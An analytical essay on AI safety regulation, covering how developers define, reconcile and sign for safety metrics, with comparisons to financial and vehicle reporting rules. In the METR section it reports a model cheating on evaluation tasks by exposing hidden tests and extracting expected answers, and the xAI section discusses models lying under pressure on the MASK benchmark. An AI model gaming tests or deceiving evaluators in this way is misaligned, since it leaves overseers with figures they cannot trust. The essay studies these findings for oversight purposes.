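No company stated a tolerance that combined severity with probability. OpenAI, for example, defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but doesn't say how likely such harm would have to be to be unacceptable. Eight of the twelve companies scored 10 percent or less on numerical thresholds for risk indicators, and many used phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without defining "meaningful". OpenAI did better on AI that speeds up AI research, where one of its thresholds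 is a generational improvement in models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months.

Control targets were weaker still. Stelling and colleagues found no company with a measurable threshold for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training). That finding is slightly too harsh on at least xAI, whose December 2025 framework required an answer rate below 1 in 20 on restricted biology and chemistry queries. But none of the twelve companies showed that its pairs of thresholds would keep remaining risk within its tolerance.

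OpenAI and Anthropic also had clauses that let them consider what competitors were doing. Anthropic reasoned that if another company had already released a dangerous capability without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic's own release would add little risk, so it might lower its requirements. This makes some sense for one company, but it is a bad rule for a regulator responsible for the total risk, because each developer can cite the others and the standard can fall without anyone deciding to lower it.

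The scores need some caution because the group graded what companies promise in their frameworks, so a careful company with a terse document could do worse than a careless one with a long document. It also graded whether a threshold exists, but not whether it is any good. The assessment comes from SaferAI, which developed the standard behind the criteria and helped G42, which came third, write its framework. The specific gaps are more informative than the ranking, and anyone can check them against the frameworks.

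### A numerical target for dishonesty

For about ten months, xAI had a numerical condition for releasing a model, which most of its competitors lacked. Its August 2025 framework required a dishonesty rate of less than 1 in 2 on MASK, a public benchmark. In MASK, a tester first puts the model in a situation that gives it a reason to lie, then separately asks what it believes. The first answer counts as a lie if the model's beliefs are consistent and the answer contradicts them.

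xAI's reasoning began with loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct a model or shut it down. xAI considered the exact scenarios speculative and hard to specify, but thought that a tendency to deceive could make them more likely. It chose MASK because models may lie under pressure, and because larger models may become more accurate without becoming more honest. It also planned to add thresholds on other benchmarks.

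Deception is relevant because a model that evades its developer's control would probably have to hide what it was doing. But MASK tests whether a model will say something false when a situation rewards it, and a model could do that often without ever working against its developer, or tell few lies on MASK and still hide one important thing. The LessWrong post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* goes further and argues that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment.

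The target is even harder to defend than the metric. A model that lied in 49 percent of the test cases would pass, and xAI gave no reason in its framework why 49 percent is acceptable and 51 is not. According to The Decoder's *Grok 4.1 tops emotional intelligence scores yet drifts into sycophancy*, the two versions of Grok 4.1 scored 49 and 46 percent, compared with 43 percent for Grok 4. Grok 4.1 therefore met the target while being less honest than Grok 4.

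xAI had also released a model that missed the target. Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model from August 2025, had a dishonesty rate of 71.9 percent, and The Information reported that the release broke xAI's safety policy. xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) nevertheless rates the model as low risk overall, partly because its dangerous capabilities were weaker than Grok 4's. That judgement may well have been right. If so, the threshold stood in for a risk that depended mainly on something else, and xAI should have paired it with a measure of capability. A weak model could then be allowed to lie more than a strong one.

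By April 2026, the figures looked much better. Grok 4.20 had a rate of 27 percent on a modified version of MASK, and xAI suggested that it might be more honest because it followed instructions better. But when testers used system prompts, the standing instructions that a business gives a model, to encourage misuse, the violation rate was 32 percent, compared with 16 percent for Grok 4. xAI attributed this increase to better obedience to system prompts. The same kind of improvement may have helped the model on the metric with a target and hurt it on a metric without one. xAI reported no MASK result for Grok 4.20's multi-agent mode because the test interfered with the agents' instructions, so nobody could tell whether the model met the condition for release in that mode.

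xAI has since dropped the threshold. Its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), in effect since June 30, contains neither MASK nor any numerical limit. xAI now commits to proceed only if it finds the risks acceptable after considering risk tiers, safety margins and all the available evidence. It argues that the likelihood of particular loss-of-control scenarios is hard to predict directly. xAI still runs MASK, and its *Grok 4.6 Model Card* from August reports a result.

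Dropping a bad target stops a regulator from mistaking a pass for safety. But outsiders could see that Grok Code Fast 1 had failed the old condition, whereas nobody outside xAI can check a model against an "overall judgment". The change also removes a number that could have exposed xAI to a fine under SB 53, though nothing shows that this was the motive. It would have been better to replace the target with a stricter limit for more capable models and explain how that limit keeps the risk within a stated tolerance.

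### Goals that a developer grades itself

Anthropic relies more on goals for its own safety work. Stelling and colleagues scored version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced that version with one that includes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals for improving its safeguards. Anthropic sets these goals and grades its own progress towards them, and it presents them as public aims rather than binding commitments.

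There is a reasonable argument for this kind of goal. Some of the safeguards that powerful models will need don't exist yet, and a company that faces a penalty for every missed goal will probably choose easy ones. A public goal still puts some pressure on the company, because outsiders can notice if it quietly misses the goal.

Meeting such a goal would not by itself show that the risk is acceptable. If the goal is to finish a security project by a certain date, meeting it shows that Anthropic did the work. A regulator would still need a control indicator to show how well the new security resists attack, and a risk indicator to show how much resistance the current model requires. A developer could complete every project on time and still have too little protection if its models improved faster than its safeguards.

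When developers grade their own performance, it is more important that an independent judge could tell whether they met a goal. The American performance law requires this of goals written in words. A goal to "improve monitoring of internal use" would fail that test, but a developer could meet it by setting a goal to detect at least 90% of staged attempts to misuse a model inside the company, with outsiders staging the attempts. The regulator could then ask why 90% is enough.

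## Defining the metric so that it can be compared

Even a well-chosen metric is of little use to a regulator if two people can calculate it from the same test results and get different numbers. In June 2026 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, published three figures for the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes with a 50% success rate. The three figures were 11.3 hours, about 71 hours and more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treated cheating.

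METR uses more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had evaluated with the same software. Sometimes it put code in its intermediate submissions to reveal a task's hidden tests, and in another task it extracted source code that revealed the expected answer. METR (2026) normally marks such attempts as failures, which gives 11.3 hours. Counting them as successes gives a figure about 24 times as high. Discarding them gives 71 hours, but this leaves no data for several of the most informative long tasks, and the estimate is extremely uncertain.

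The rule also affects how the model ranks. Transformer notes that at 11.3 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol is roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. At 270 hours, it would apparently be far ahead of both.

The best rule depends on the regulator's goal. A regulator who wants to know whether a model can do a month of honest engineering should count cheating as failure. But if the worry is cyberattacks, a model that finds and exploits a bug in its test environment has demonstrated part of the dangerous skill, and a rule that scores this as failure would hide it. METR didn't consider any of the three figures robust. It relied on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not far beyond the state of the art. Because METR published all three figures with their rules, readers could see how much the result depended on the scoring rule. A developer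 that gave each audience only one figure could truthfully report 11.3 hours to its regulator and 270 hours to its customers.

The same thing happened with the Social Security Administration's phone line, where the average wait depended on how the agency counted callbacks.

### What a definition must fix

A definition is complete if a stranger with the raw results can reproduce the reported number. For most safety metrics, that means specifying seven things. The table applies them to a developer that reports a 98 percent refusal rate after its model refused 9,800 of 10,000 harmful requests.

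| Element | What the developer states | How it could affect the 98 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Event | What counts as a refusal | The model may decline a request and then give half of the recipe anyway |
| Denominator | What the developer divides by | If the 200 answers fall in 200 of 1,000 conversations, the model held firm in only 80 percent of conversations |
| Population | Which requests, topics, languages and users the figure covers | A rate of 99.5 percent on 9,000 English requests and 84.5 percent on 1,000 in other languages averages 98 percent |
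| Period | The dates of the test or of the user traffic | A test in March misses a jailbreak that spreads in April |
| Model and safeguard version | The exact model, its standing instructions, filters and tools | A filter may block requests that the model would have answered |
| Scoring rule | Who or what grades the answers, how many attempts count, and what happens to doubtful cases | An automated grader may mistake a polite, useful answer for a refusal |
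| Exclusions | What the developer left out, how much of it and why | Dropping 150 of the 200 answers as "grader errors" raises the rate to 99.5 percent |

The model version needs particular care because a model often exists in several forms. OpenAI gave METR the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol and a "railfree" one, apparently without the usual safeguards. A reader could infer little about one version from the other's refusal rate. METR also believes that the prompts in its testing software and the exact wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so a full definition includes the prompts.

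Small technical settings can matter as much as the prompts. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues built HarmBench, a public test of whether attackers can get harmful answers from a model, and reported in 2024 that changing the maximum answer length could change the measured success rate of attacks by up to 30 percent. Few officials would think to ask about answer length, so a developer should attach its full test settings even if the main report defines the metric in only a paragraph.

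Developers should report counts alongside percentages. If a developer reports 9,800 refusals, 200 answers and a list of excluded cases, a regulator who disagrees with an exclusion can put those cases back and recalculate. A regulator given only "98 percent" has to ask the developer for a new figure.

### What financial regulators require

Companies have long given investors metrics they define themselves, such as monthly active users or profit before costs that management considers unusual. Financial regulators mostly allow this, provided that the companies explain the metrics.

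The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) issued guidance in the Federal Register (2020) on measures such as sales per square foot, active users and the number of data breaches. Under the guidance, a company that discloses such a measure should generally define it clearly, show how it is calculated, explain why it is useful to investors, and describe how management uses it to run the business. The company should also consider whether investors need to know about any estimates or assumptions behind the figure, and whether its internal controls keep the figure accurate and consistent.

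An AI regulator should borrow the SEC's requirement that the metrics a company reports not differ materially from those its managers use to make decisions. The SEC wants investors to see a company "through the eyes of management". If a developer reports how often its model refuses single requests, but the executives who approve releases look at how long a skilled attacker needs to get past the model's safeguards, the regulator should receive the second figure. A developer that can't name any decision in which it used a metric probably produced it for the report.

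Much of the guidance only lists what companies "should consider", and the SEC often enforces its expectations by letter. In one exchange that JD Supra reproduces, SEC staff noticed that a company discussed subscriber numbers and churn on its earnings calls. They asked the company to include these measures in its formal report, with figures for earlier periods, or explain why it shouldn't. The company agreed to add them. An AI regulator could do the same with figures that a developer publishes in a launch post but leaves out of its safety report.

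International accounting rules will become stricter for financial years that begin on or after January 1, 2027, when the International Accounting Standards Board's *IFRS 18 Presentation and Disclosure in Financial Statements* becomes mandatory. It covers "management-defined performance measures", which are subtotals of income and expenses that the standards don't define and that a company uses in public to convey management's view of its overall performance. Adjusted operating profit is a typical example. Regulators in Britain and the EU had already been scrutinising such figures because companies calculated them inconsistently and explained them poorly, according to IFRScommunity's *Identification of Management-Defined Performance Measures (MPMs)*.

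Under IFRS 18, a company must disclose all its management-defined performance measures in a single note to its accounts. For each measure, it must explain what the measure conveys, why management finds it useful and how the company calculates it. The company must also warn readers that other companies' measures with similar names may not be comparable. It needs evidence to claim that a subtotal it uses in public falls outside the rule because the subtotal doesn't reflect management's view.

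The most important addition is a reconciliation, which lists each adjustment between the company's own figure and the nearest figure defined by the standards. It goes in the notes to the financial statements, so auditors examine it along with the rest of the accounts. The metrics covered by the SEC's guidance appear in management's discussion of the results, which auditors don't audit.

### A reconciliation with numbers

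The IASB's *Illustrative Examples on IFRS 18 Presentation and Disclosure in Financial Statements* includes a reconciliation for XYZ Group, a fictional manufacturer. The amounts below are in thousands of currency units.

| | Earlier year | Later year |
|---|---|---|
| Operating profit, as the standard defines it | 51,800 | 57,000 |
| Add back: write-downs of assets | 1,500 | 6,100 |
| Add back: litigation | 3,500 | 0 |
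| Add back: closing factories | 0 | 3,800 |
| Remove: gains on selling property and equipment | 0 | −1,800 |
| Adjusted operating profit, as the company defines it | 56,800 | 65,100 |

In the later year, the company's own figure is 14 percent higher than the standard one. It also grows by 15 percent, compared with 10 percent for the standard figure. An investor who saw only adjusted profit could not tell that a third of the growth rate came from the adjustments.

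A sceptical reader can question the individual lines. XYZ adjusts for items that it doesn't expect to arise again for several years, yet it writes down research and development assets in both years, by 1,500 and then 1,600. It generally treats lawsuits over regulatory violations as non-recurring because it has measures to prevent them. An AI developer could similarly leave a successful jailbreak out of its figures because it has since patched the weakness. That may be reasonable for one jailbreak, but if the developer patches a new one every month, the excluded jailbreaks are a better guide to next month's performance than the headline figure.

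American companies have had to reconcile adjusted profits to standard ones since 2003, when the SEC's Regulation G took effect. *SEC Scrutiny and the Evolution of Non-GAAP Reporting* (Kolev, Marquardt and McVay, 2008) examines the results by testing whether the costs that companies excluded from adjusted earnings predicted later operating earnings. Such a link would suggest that companies had labelled regular costs as one-offs.

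After the SEC intervened, the costs that companies excluded from adjusted earnings were more likely to be temporary. The companies that stopped publishing adjusted earnings had made worse exclusions than the others, so the rules seem to have eliminated some of the most misleading figures. However, the quality of exclusions in one category, "special items", declined, probably because managers moved ordinary costs into the category that was easiest to defend.

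The study can't isolate the effect of reconciliation, because the SEC had also warned companies about misleading figures and Congress had tightened corporate reporting law at about the same time. Still, it gives a regulator good reason to require reconciliations and to check what is counted in each category of exclusion. Developers required to list their exclusions could misuse categories such as "grader error" and "request out of scope", as companies have misused "special items". A regulator could ask for a few random examples from each category, as the EU code already does for evaluation results.

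### Reconciling a safety figure

An AI developer can make its own figure comparable by reporting it beside a result on a shared test and explaining the difference. In a hypothetical case, a developer reports that 2 percent of harmful requests succeed against its model, while a shared test gives 22 percent. The developer can explain the gap by changing one condition of its own test at a time until it matches the shared test.

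| Test conditions | Requests that succeed |
|---|---|
| Developer's own test: one attempt per request, filter on, only complete answers count | 2% |
| Count partial answers too | 5% |
| Also allow ten attempts per request | 12% |
| Also turn off the filter that screens requests before the model sees them | 18% |
| Also replace the developer's requests with those in the shared test | 22% |

A regulator can now judge each difference separately. Ignoring partial answers is hard to defend if half a recipe helps an attacker, and so is counting only one attempt, because attackers can try again. If the filter runs in every version of the product, a test without it exaggerates the danger to the public, though it still indicates what a thief could do with a stolen copy of the model. If some business customers can turn the filter off, the developer needs a separate figure for them.

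The most relevant number for the public product would therefore be the result of the shared test with the filter on. The regulator can't calculate it by subtracting six percentage points from 22. Unlike adjustments in a company's accounts, which add up to the same total in any order, adjustments in a safety test interact. A filter that stops most first attempts might stop far fewer attackers who have ten tries and harder requests. The developer has to run that combination, and it should state the order of its adjustments because the size of each one depends on that order.

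The last step is the least informative, because it shows that the shared requests are harder for this model to resist, but the developer's own requests might still be closer to what real criminals ask for. The developer should explain the difference with examples. It should also give its own figure no more prominence than the shared one, as IFRS 18 already requires for extra subtotals in the main financial statements.

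A shared test becomes partly self-defined when a developer modifies it, as xAI did with MASK for Grok 4.20. To compare that model's dishonesty rate with Grok 4's, a reader would need at least one model's score on both versions. Running an old model on the new test usually takes little effort, and it is the simplest way to reconcile the results that a regulator could demand.

### When no shared measure exists

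Reconciliation works for profit because accountants first agreed on a standard profit figure. The number of active users has no such standard, so the SEC doesn't require companies to reconcile it and relies on their definition and explanation instead. Many AI safety metrics also lack a standard. For example, there is no shared measure of how well a developer detects misuse by its own staff, or of how long its security would hold off a foreign intelligence service. A public test of that security might be impossible, since each company's defences differ and a detailed test would help attackers.

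Even a shared measure can become unreliable. METR's time horizon is about the closest the field has to a common scale for long software tasks, but 270 hours is far beyond the range in which METR considers its tasks reliable. Reconciling a self-defined metric to that figure would give a false impression of precision.

Developers can make their metrics more comparable by exchanging tests. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran some of their internal safety evaluations on each other's public models. In one of OpenAI's tests of factual accuracy, Claude models declined to answer up to 70 percent of the questions, while OpenAI's reasoning models answered more and made more errors. The error rate in such a test depends heavily on whether the denominator includes unanswered questions, which two developers using separate tests and denominators might never have noticed.

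If an exchange is impractical, the report should state that no comparable measure exists. The regulator can still track that developer's figure over time as long as the definition stays the same, but it shouldn't use the figure to rank the developer against others.

### California's count of disengagements

The regulator can also define the metric itself, as California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) did for self-driving cars. Companies that test these cars on public roads with a safety driver must report each year how far the cars drove and how often they "disengaged". Under the regulation, a disengagement occurs when the technology fails or when safe operation requires the driver to take over immediately.

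Journalists and investors soon used the reports to rank companies by miles per disengagement. For 2019, the Chinese company Baidu reported 6 disengagements in about 108,000 miles, or one every 18,050 miles. Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Google's parent, reported 110 in 1.45 million miles, or one every 13,219. Baidu ranked above Waymo with less than a tenth of the driving. Baidu's figure for 2018 was about 206 miles per disengagement.

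The regulation defined the event and the period but not the population. Each company chose its own roads, and a mile on a quiet suburban street counted the same as a mile in central San Francisco. Companies also had to judge which takeovers had been necessary for safety. In 2020, Kyle Vogt, a co-founder of Waymo's rival Cruise, called it a myth that disengagements showed whether a car was ready for the public. His criticism is sound, though he had a commercial interest in making it.

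The incentive created by counting disengagements was a worse problem than the lack of comparability. A safety driver who takes over early makes the company's number look worse, so a company that cared about its ranking had a reason to encourage its drivers to wait. The count also became less useful as the technology matured, because it covered test driving but not miles driven under a commercial deployment permit. In 2025, the DMV proposed replacing disengagement reports with reports of system failures that affect the driving.

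A prescribed metric can therefore be hard to compare and poorly aligned with its goal, and still remain in force for a decade. The reports had some value because they forced companies to disclose their mileage and describe what had gone wrong. But the descriptions were probably more useful to an engineer at the DMV than the widely quoted ratio.

### Europe's templates for online platforms

The EU has recently moved from self-defined to prescribed reporting for online platforms. Its Digital Services Act requires them to publish figures on content moderation, including how much content they remove, how many complaints they receive, and how accurate their automated systems are. The largest platforms published their first reports in autumn 2023, each in its own format, which made the platforms difficult to compare.

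The act gave the European Commission the power to issue templates, and the Commission issued them in November 2024. Platforms had to start collecting data in the new format in July 2025, and the first harmonised reports were due in early 2026. The templates set common reporting periods and common categories of content. The machine-readable summaries that Illinois will require from AI developers have no such categories.

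Templates have limits too. If a platform removes few posts for hate speech, it may have few such posts or it may be bad at finding them. A platform that estimates its error rate from successful appeals will miss every wrong removal that users didn't appeal. A common template can ensure that all platforms fill in the same fields, but the regulator must still define how to calculate each figure.

The order in which the Commission acted is the part most worth copying. It let platforms report in their own way, saw which figures they could produce, and then standardised the reports. This took more than two years, and the harmonised reports are too recent to show whether they will help the Commission enforce the act better. Still, the Commission was able to base its templates on real reports, and it didn't need a new law because the legislature had already given it the power to standardise them.

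### Who would define "safety research"?

California may soon face this choice for AI. In October 2026, State Senator Josh Becker announced a Frontier AI Safety Act that would require major developers to devote a percentage of their research to safety, report the investment publicly and have it independently verified. The announcement, as described in KALW's *California lawmaker to introduce bill establishing safeguards for AI*, included neither the percentage nor a definition of safety research.

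How a developer defines safety research could matter more than the percentage it reports. A developer might spend $10 billion a year on research, including $200 million on studying and testing for dangerous behaviour, $300 million on protecting its models from theft, and $1.5 billion on training them to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. If only the first item counts as safety research, the share is 2 percent. Adding security raises it to 5 percent, and adding the training as well raises it to 20 percent.

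A developer could reasonably argue for the broadest definition, because research on following instructions may well improve safety, as it may have done for Grok 4.20's honesty. But this research also makes the product more useful, so the developer would pay for it without any law. If the bill is meant to produce research that wouldn't otherwise happen, counting this work would let a company comply by relabelling research it already funds.

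The percentage also depends on whether the denominator, research spending, includes the computing power for large training runs or only staff and experiments. If $6 billion of the $10 billion is spent on training runs and the law excludes them, the narrow 2 percent becomes 5 percent even though safety spending hasn't changed. Anthropic's proposed federal rules would apply to certain developers that spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). If lawmakers used the same definition of research spending for this threshold and for the safety percentage, companies would have an incentive to interpret it narrowly, because a smaller total could keep a company below the threshold and would raise the safety percentage of a company above it.

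Financial accounts can help with the denominator. Companies that report research and development as a separate expense under IFRS 18 must describe what that expense includes, and American rules require companies to disclose the total, which auditors already check. A developer could start from that total and reconcile it to its safety figure, listing everything it left out. This should become easier as developers go public, which KALW reported Anthropic was preparing to do.

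Accounts don't separate safety research from other research, however, so someone has to decide what counts as safety research. If the developer decides, an independent verifier can confirm only that the money went where the developer claims, and could certify either the 20 percent figure or the 2 percent figure. A state agency would be a better choice. It could publish a list of categories, such as testing for dangerous capabilities, security, and training that serves both safety and sales, and require a separate amount for each. Readers who think the last category shouldn't count could then leave it out.

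Even if perfectly defined, the metric would measure effort rather than results. A company could spend 20 percent of its research budget on safety and learn nothing useful, while a company that found a cheaper way to run the same safety experiments would report a lower share. The figure might help lawmakers see whether safety work is keeping up with the rest of the industry, but it can't show whether a particular model is safe to release.

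### Self-defined, prescribed or both?

The best argument for prescribed metrics is that a limit means little if the company it applies to controls the measurement. If a state capped successful attacks at 5 percent, the developer in the earlier example would pass with 2 percent on its own test but fail with 22 percent on the shared one. Prescribed metrics also help an official who can inspect only one of five developers this quarter choose which one. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, and other groups made a related argument about safety rules in general in a September letter to Senate leaders (ARI, 2026). They asked Congress to have the government, rather than AI companies, set binding standards, because companies "cannot be trusted with setting the rules that protect public safety".

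The case for self-defined metrics is also strong, largely because of what happened with disengagements. The DMV chose a plausible measure when self-driving cars were new, and companies were still reporting it long after its faults were well known. AI tests go out of date even faster. Developers can also train a model, deliberately or by accident, on a test that never changes. A company that knows its product may spot a danger that no standard test covers, but it has less reason to measure that danger if the law rewards it only for the standard score.

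Each side is mostly right about the other's weakness, so a mixed system makes the most sense. The regulator would prescribe the seven elements of a definition for every metric, along with a few shared tests that it could replace without new legislation. Developers would keep their own metrics and reconcile them to the shared tests where they measure the same thing. The regulator could keep some test questions secret and change them regularly to make the tests harder to train on.

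The FRONTIER Act, introduced in Congress in July 2026, would set one public standard, the adequate mitigation of catastrophic risk, and leave the testing methods to competing organisations that the government would license. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed and promotes this model, rightly argues that lawmakers can't write perfect rules and freeze them in place. The government could also revoke the licence of a verifier that did poor work. But if each verifier improves its own methods, a regulator could receive figures that differ because the methods do, so licensed verifiers would need common definitions at least as much as developers do.

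The main objection to the mixed system is the cost of making developers run tests they consider inferior to their own. For companies with more than $500 million in revenue, a few extra test runs are a minor expense. The extra runs also let a developer whose own test is better than the shared one demonstrate this to the regulator, who can see in the reconciliation where the two diverge and adopt the better test in the next revision.

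## Naming the person who answers for the figure

A regulator who doubts a well-defined figure may still want to know why the developer set that target, how its staff got the number, or whether anyone checked the report before sending it. Different people usually know these answers, so the report should name more than one person.

The accountable executive owns the goal and answers for the figure that measures progress towards it. The producer runs the test and calculates the result, and the attester signs a statement that the report is true. The table gives examples for a developer that reports a 98 percent refusal rate against a target of 95 percent.

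| Role | Who it might be | What an overseer can ask |
|---|---|---|
| Accountable executive | The executive who can delay a release or pay for a better safeguard | Why is 95 percent enough? What will you change if the next model misses it? |
| Producer | The head of the testing team | Which answers did you exclude? Did anyone ask you to rerun the test after a bad result? |
| Attester | The chief executive | What did you check before you signed? Do you know of any result that contradicts this one? |

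An executive who produces the figure for her own goal scores her own performance. If the goal instead belongs to the person who normally produces the figure, such as a head of testing, that person may be honest but unable to fix problems, because they can rarely postpone a launch. The person who attests to the figure can be senior to both, but their signature gives little assurance if they have never spoken to the people who ran the test.

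### Goal leaders and their quarterly reviews

In American agencies, the accountable executive is the goal leader required by the 2010 performance act. Title 31 of the U.S. Code requires the head of the agency and its chief operating officer to meet the leader of each top-priority goal at least once a quarter to review recent progress, the trend and the chance of meeting the target. They also sort the goals by risk of failure and look for ways to improve those most at risk. In December 2024, Congress added a yearly review of the agency's longer-term goals with the officials responsible for them.

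The goal leader often had a deputy who collected and analysed the data, so the person who answered for the figure was not the one who produced it. GAO examined 47 of the 103 priority goals for 2012 and 2013 and interviewed 46 goal leaders. Seven were heads or acting heads of their agencies. Most goal leaders said the title helped, typically because it made the goal more visible or made it easier to coordinate with other offices. About a third said it had no effect on whether they achieved the goal. One housing official, for example, considered the title a description of the work on homelessness he was already leading.

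The title also had little bearing on how agencies judged these officials. GAO read 32 goal leaders' individual performance plans, which agencies use to appraise senior staff. Only 12 made the official responsible for the goal, and only one tied the official's performance standards to the goal's results. Another 12 leaders had no plan because the law doesn't require one for Senate-confirmed presidential appointees. That group included all seven agency heads, so formal accountability for the result was weakest among the most powerful leaders.

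Many goal leaders didn't stay long enough to answer for their targets. Twenty of the 47 goals changed leader in the 20 months between publication and the deadline. An AI regulator would have the same problem if the executive who chose a threshold left before the model reached it. A developer should therefore notify the regulator when an accountable executive changes, and the successor should confirm or revise the target in writing.

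The White House budget office later told agencies, in its 2018 guidance, to align goal leaders' performance plans with their goals. GAO closed its recommendation as implemented, citing that guidance rather than a second review of the plans.

The evidence for review meetings is better than the evidence for the goal leader title, although most of it comes from the agencies themselves. In a 2015 GAO survey, 21 of the 22 agencies that held review meetings in person said the meetings improved their ability to hold goal leaders and other officials accountable. All 22 reported more progress on their priority goals. The respondents were the officials who support the reviews, so they had a reason to rate them favorably. GAO checked documents from 12 agencies but could confirm from them only that the meetings took place and what they covered.

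The survey is more useful for comparing agencies. All 13 that credited the reviews with a major effect on performance also said they always or often agreed on specific follow-up actions. The perceived effect had a correlation of 0.72 with agreeing on actions and 0.80 with checking at the next meeting whether people had carried them out. Well-run agencies may simply be better at both following up and improving performance. Still, the Defense Department, which rarely agreed on follow-up actions, was the only agency that saw no effect on accountability.

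A 2014 review at the Social Security Administration changed what its staff did. The agency wanted to raise registrations for its online accounts by 15 percent a year, but data for the review indicated that it would miss the target because new features, such as ordering a replacement card, would not be ready in time. Its leaders asked each office what it would contribute instead, and the communications office listed 26 activities. The agency still missed that year's target, but new registrations in October 2014 were 46 percent higher than a year earlier. Officials credited the review, although nobody can know how many people would have registered anyway.

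An AI regulator could ask for the minutes of such a meeting, or at least the list of actions, each with an owner and a due date.

### Signing for the whole report

Goal leaders answer to their own superiors. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, makes corporate executives answer to the public for what their companies report. Under section 302, the chief executive and chief financial officer sign every quarterly and annual report. They certify that they have read the report, that to their knowledge it contains no materially false statement or misleading omission, and that the accounts fairly present the company's finances.

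The executives who sign the certificate also accept responsibility for internal controls, the procedures that bring them accurate information. They must evaluate these controls and tell the auditors and the board's audit committee about serious weaknesses and about any fraud by managers or by staff with a significant role in the controls. A chief executive can't personally check thousands of transactions, but this part of the certificate gives the executive a reason to build a system that does. In many companies, lower-level managers sign for their own units before the chief executive signs for the whole company.

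The effect of executives' signatures is hard to separate from that of the other reforms of 2002. The cleanest test came that summer, when the Securities and Exchange Commission ordered executives at several hundred large companies to swear to their accounts by a set date. Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem (2007) found no detectable market reaction, whether or not a company's executives certified on time. Beverly Hirtle (2006) of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, however, found that share prices rose at bank holding companies that certified. She suggested that investors learn more from a signature when a company is opaque. That would favour certification for AI developers, since outsiders can see very little of what happens inside them.

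Cohen, Dey and Lys (2008) found that companies manipulated their accounting estimates less after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. But they were still under pressure to reach an earnings figure, and they more often did so by changing how they ran the business, for instance by cutting research or offering discounts to bring sales forward. A developer whose chief executive certifies its refusal rate might likewise stop excluding awkward cases and start training the model on requests that resemble the test.

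A signature also doesn't prove what the signer knew. Five former finance chiefs of HealthSouth, a hospital company, pleaded guilty over a large accounting fraud. Richard Scrushy, its chief executive, was the first chief executive to stand trial under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. He blamed his subordinates, and a jury acquitted him in 2005, though a judge in a civil case later ordered him to pay nearly $2.9 billion.

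### Britain's statements of responsibilities

A British parliamentary commission found that senior bankers had avoided blame for failures by claiming ignorance or pointing to collective decisions. The British regime is meant to prevent this by settling in advance who is responsible for what. Since March 2016, regulators have had to approve each senior manager of a bank, and each application includes a statement of responsibilities setting out what the person will run. The bank also keeps a map of how the statements fit together, which makes gaps easier to find.

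The regulators require a bank to make a named senior manager responsible for the production and integrity of its financial information and regulatory reporting. If the bank breaks a rule, the regulators can penalise the manager in charge of the area where the breach occurred, but only if they prove that the manager failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it.

The case closest to self-reporting concerns Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays. In 2019 the bank sent the Financial Conduct Authority a letter about his relationship with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Staley did not write the letter, but he approved it. The authority later found that it contained two misleading statements and decided to ban him from senior roles in the industry. A tribunal upheld the ban in 2025 and set his fine at about £1.1 million. An executive who approves a statement to a regulator can therefore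 be held personally responsible for it, even if someone else wrote it.

Evidence of a wider change is weaker. When the Prudential Regulation Authority, the other regulator that runs the regime, evaluated it in 2020, nearly all the firms it surveyed reported a positive effect on individual behaviour, but they were describing their own conduct to their supervisor. Every bank also joined on the same day, so the evaluation had no similar banks outside the regime for comparison. Both regimes have probably made executives more careful about what they sign, but there is little evidence that they made companies safer.

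### What AI developers must say about responsibility

None of the AI rules or documents covered here ties a named person to a particular metric. SB 53 requires a large developer's safety framework to describe the "internal governance practices" that ensure the company implements the framework. The law doesn't require the company to name an officer or have anyone certify its reports, and the penalty for a false statement falls on the company. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature first passed required developers to designate senior personnel responsible for compliance, but the final text follows SB 53's approach to governance.

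SB 53 makes it harder for executives to claim they didn't know about dangers their staff reported. A large developer must give staff an anonymous way to report dangers, and must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least every quarter. The law has no equivalent rule for bad test results.

The EU code goes furthest, requiring signatories to divide up responsibility for overseeing, owning, monitoring and providing assurance about systemic risk. It presumes that a company has done this properly if, among other things, a board committee handles oversight, executives in charge of core work such as research own the risks, and a different executive who doesn't run that work handles the monitoring. This is close to the separation between accountable executive and producer, but the code assigns people to risks and processes rather than to figures, so a company could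 comply fully and still have nobody who answers for its refusal rate.

Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a voluntary White House accord in September 2026. It provides for a board committee, internal controls and an external auditor, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). A board committee can question executives and, if the board agrees, dismiss them. But it spreads responsibility over several part-time directors, and the British commission complained about this kind of collective responsibility.

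Developers' own frameworks describe how decisions are made in more detail than who is responsible for the risks. Stelling and colleagues assessed twelve companies. Ten scored at least 50 percent for explaining how they decide whether to go ahead with a model, but seven scored 10 percent or less for identifying who owns the risks. Only Microsoft explicitly assigned risks to designated senior executives. G42 had a governance board that included its general counsel and its head of technology risk, and OpenAI had a group of safety advisers who made recommendations to its leaders.

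Anthropic came closest to a goal leader with its Responsible Scaling Officer, who approved relevant training and release decisions and oversaw whether the policy had enough resources. In 2024 it gave the job to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether the officer was meant to make the decisions or to challenge them. This matters because a regulator would ask a decision-maker to defend a threshold, but would ask a challenger when he last objected to one. Their assessment covers frameworks from before Anthropic's 2026 rewrite, so some of these arrangements may have changed.

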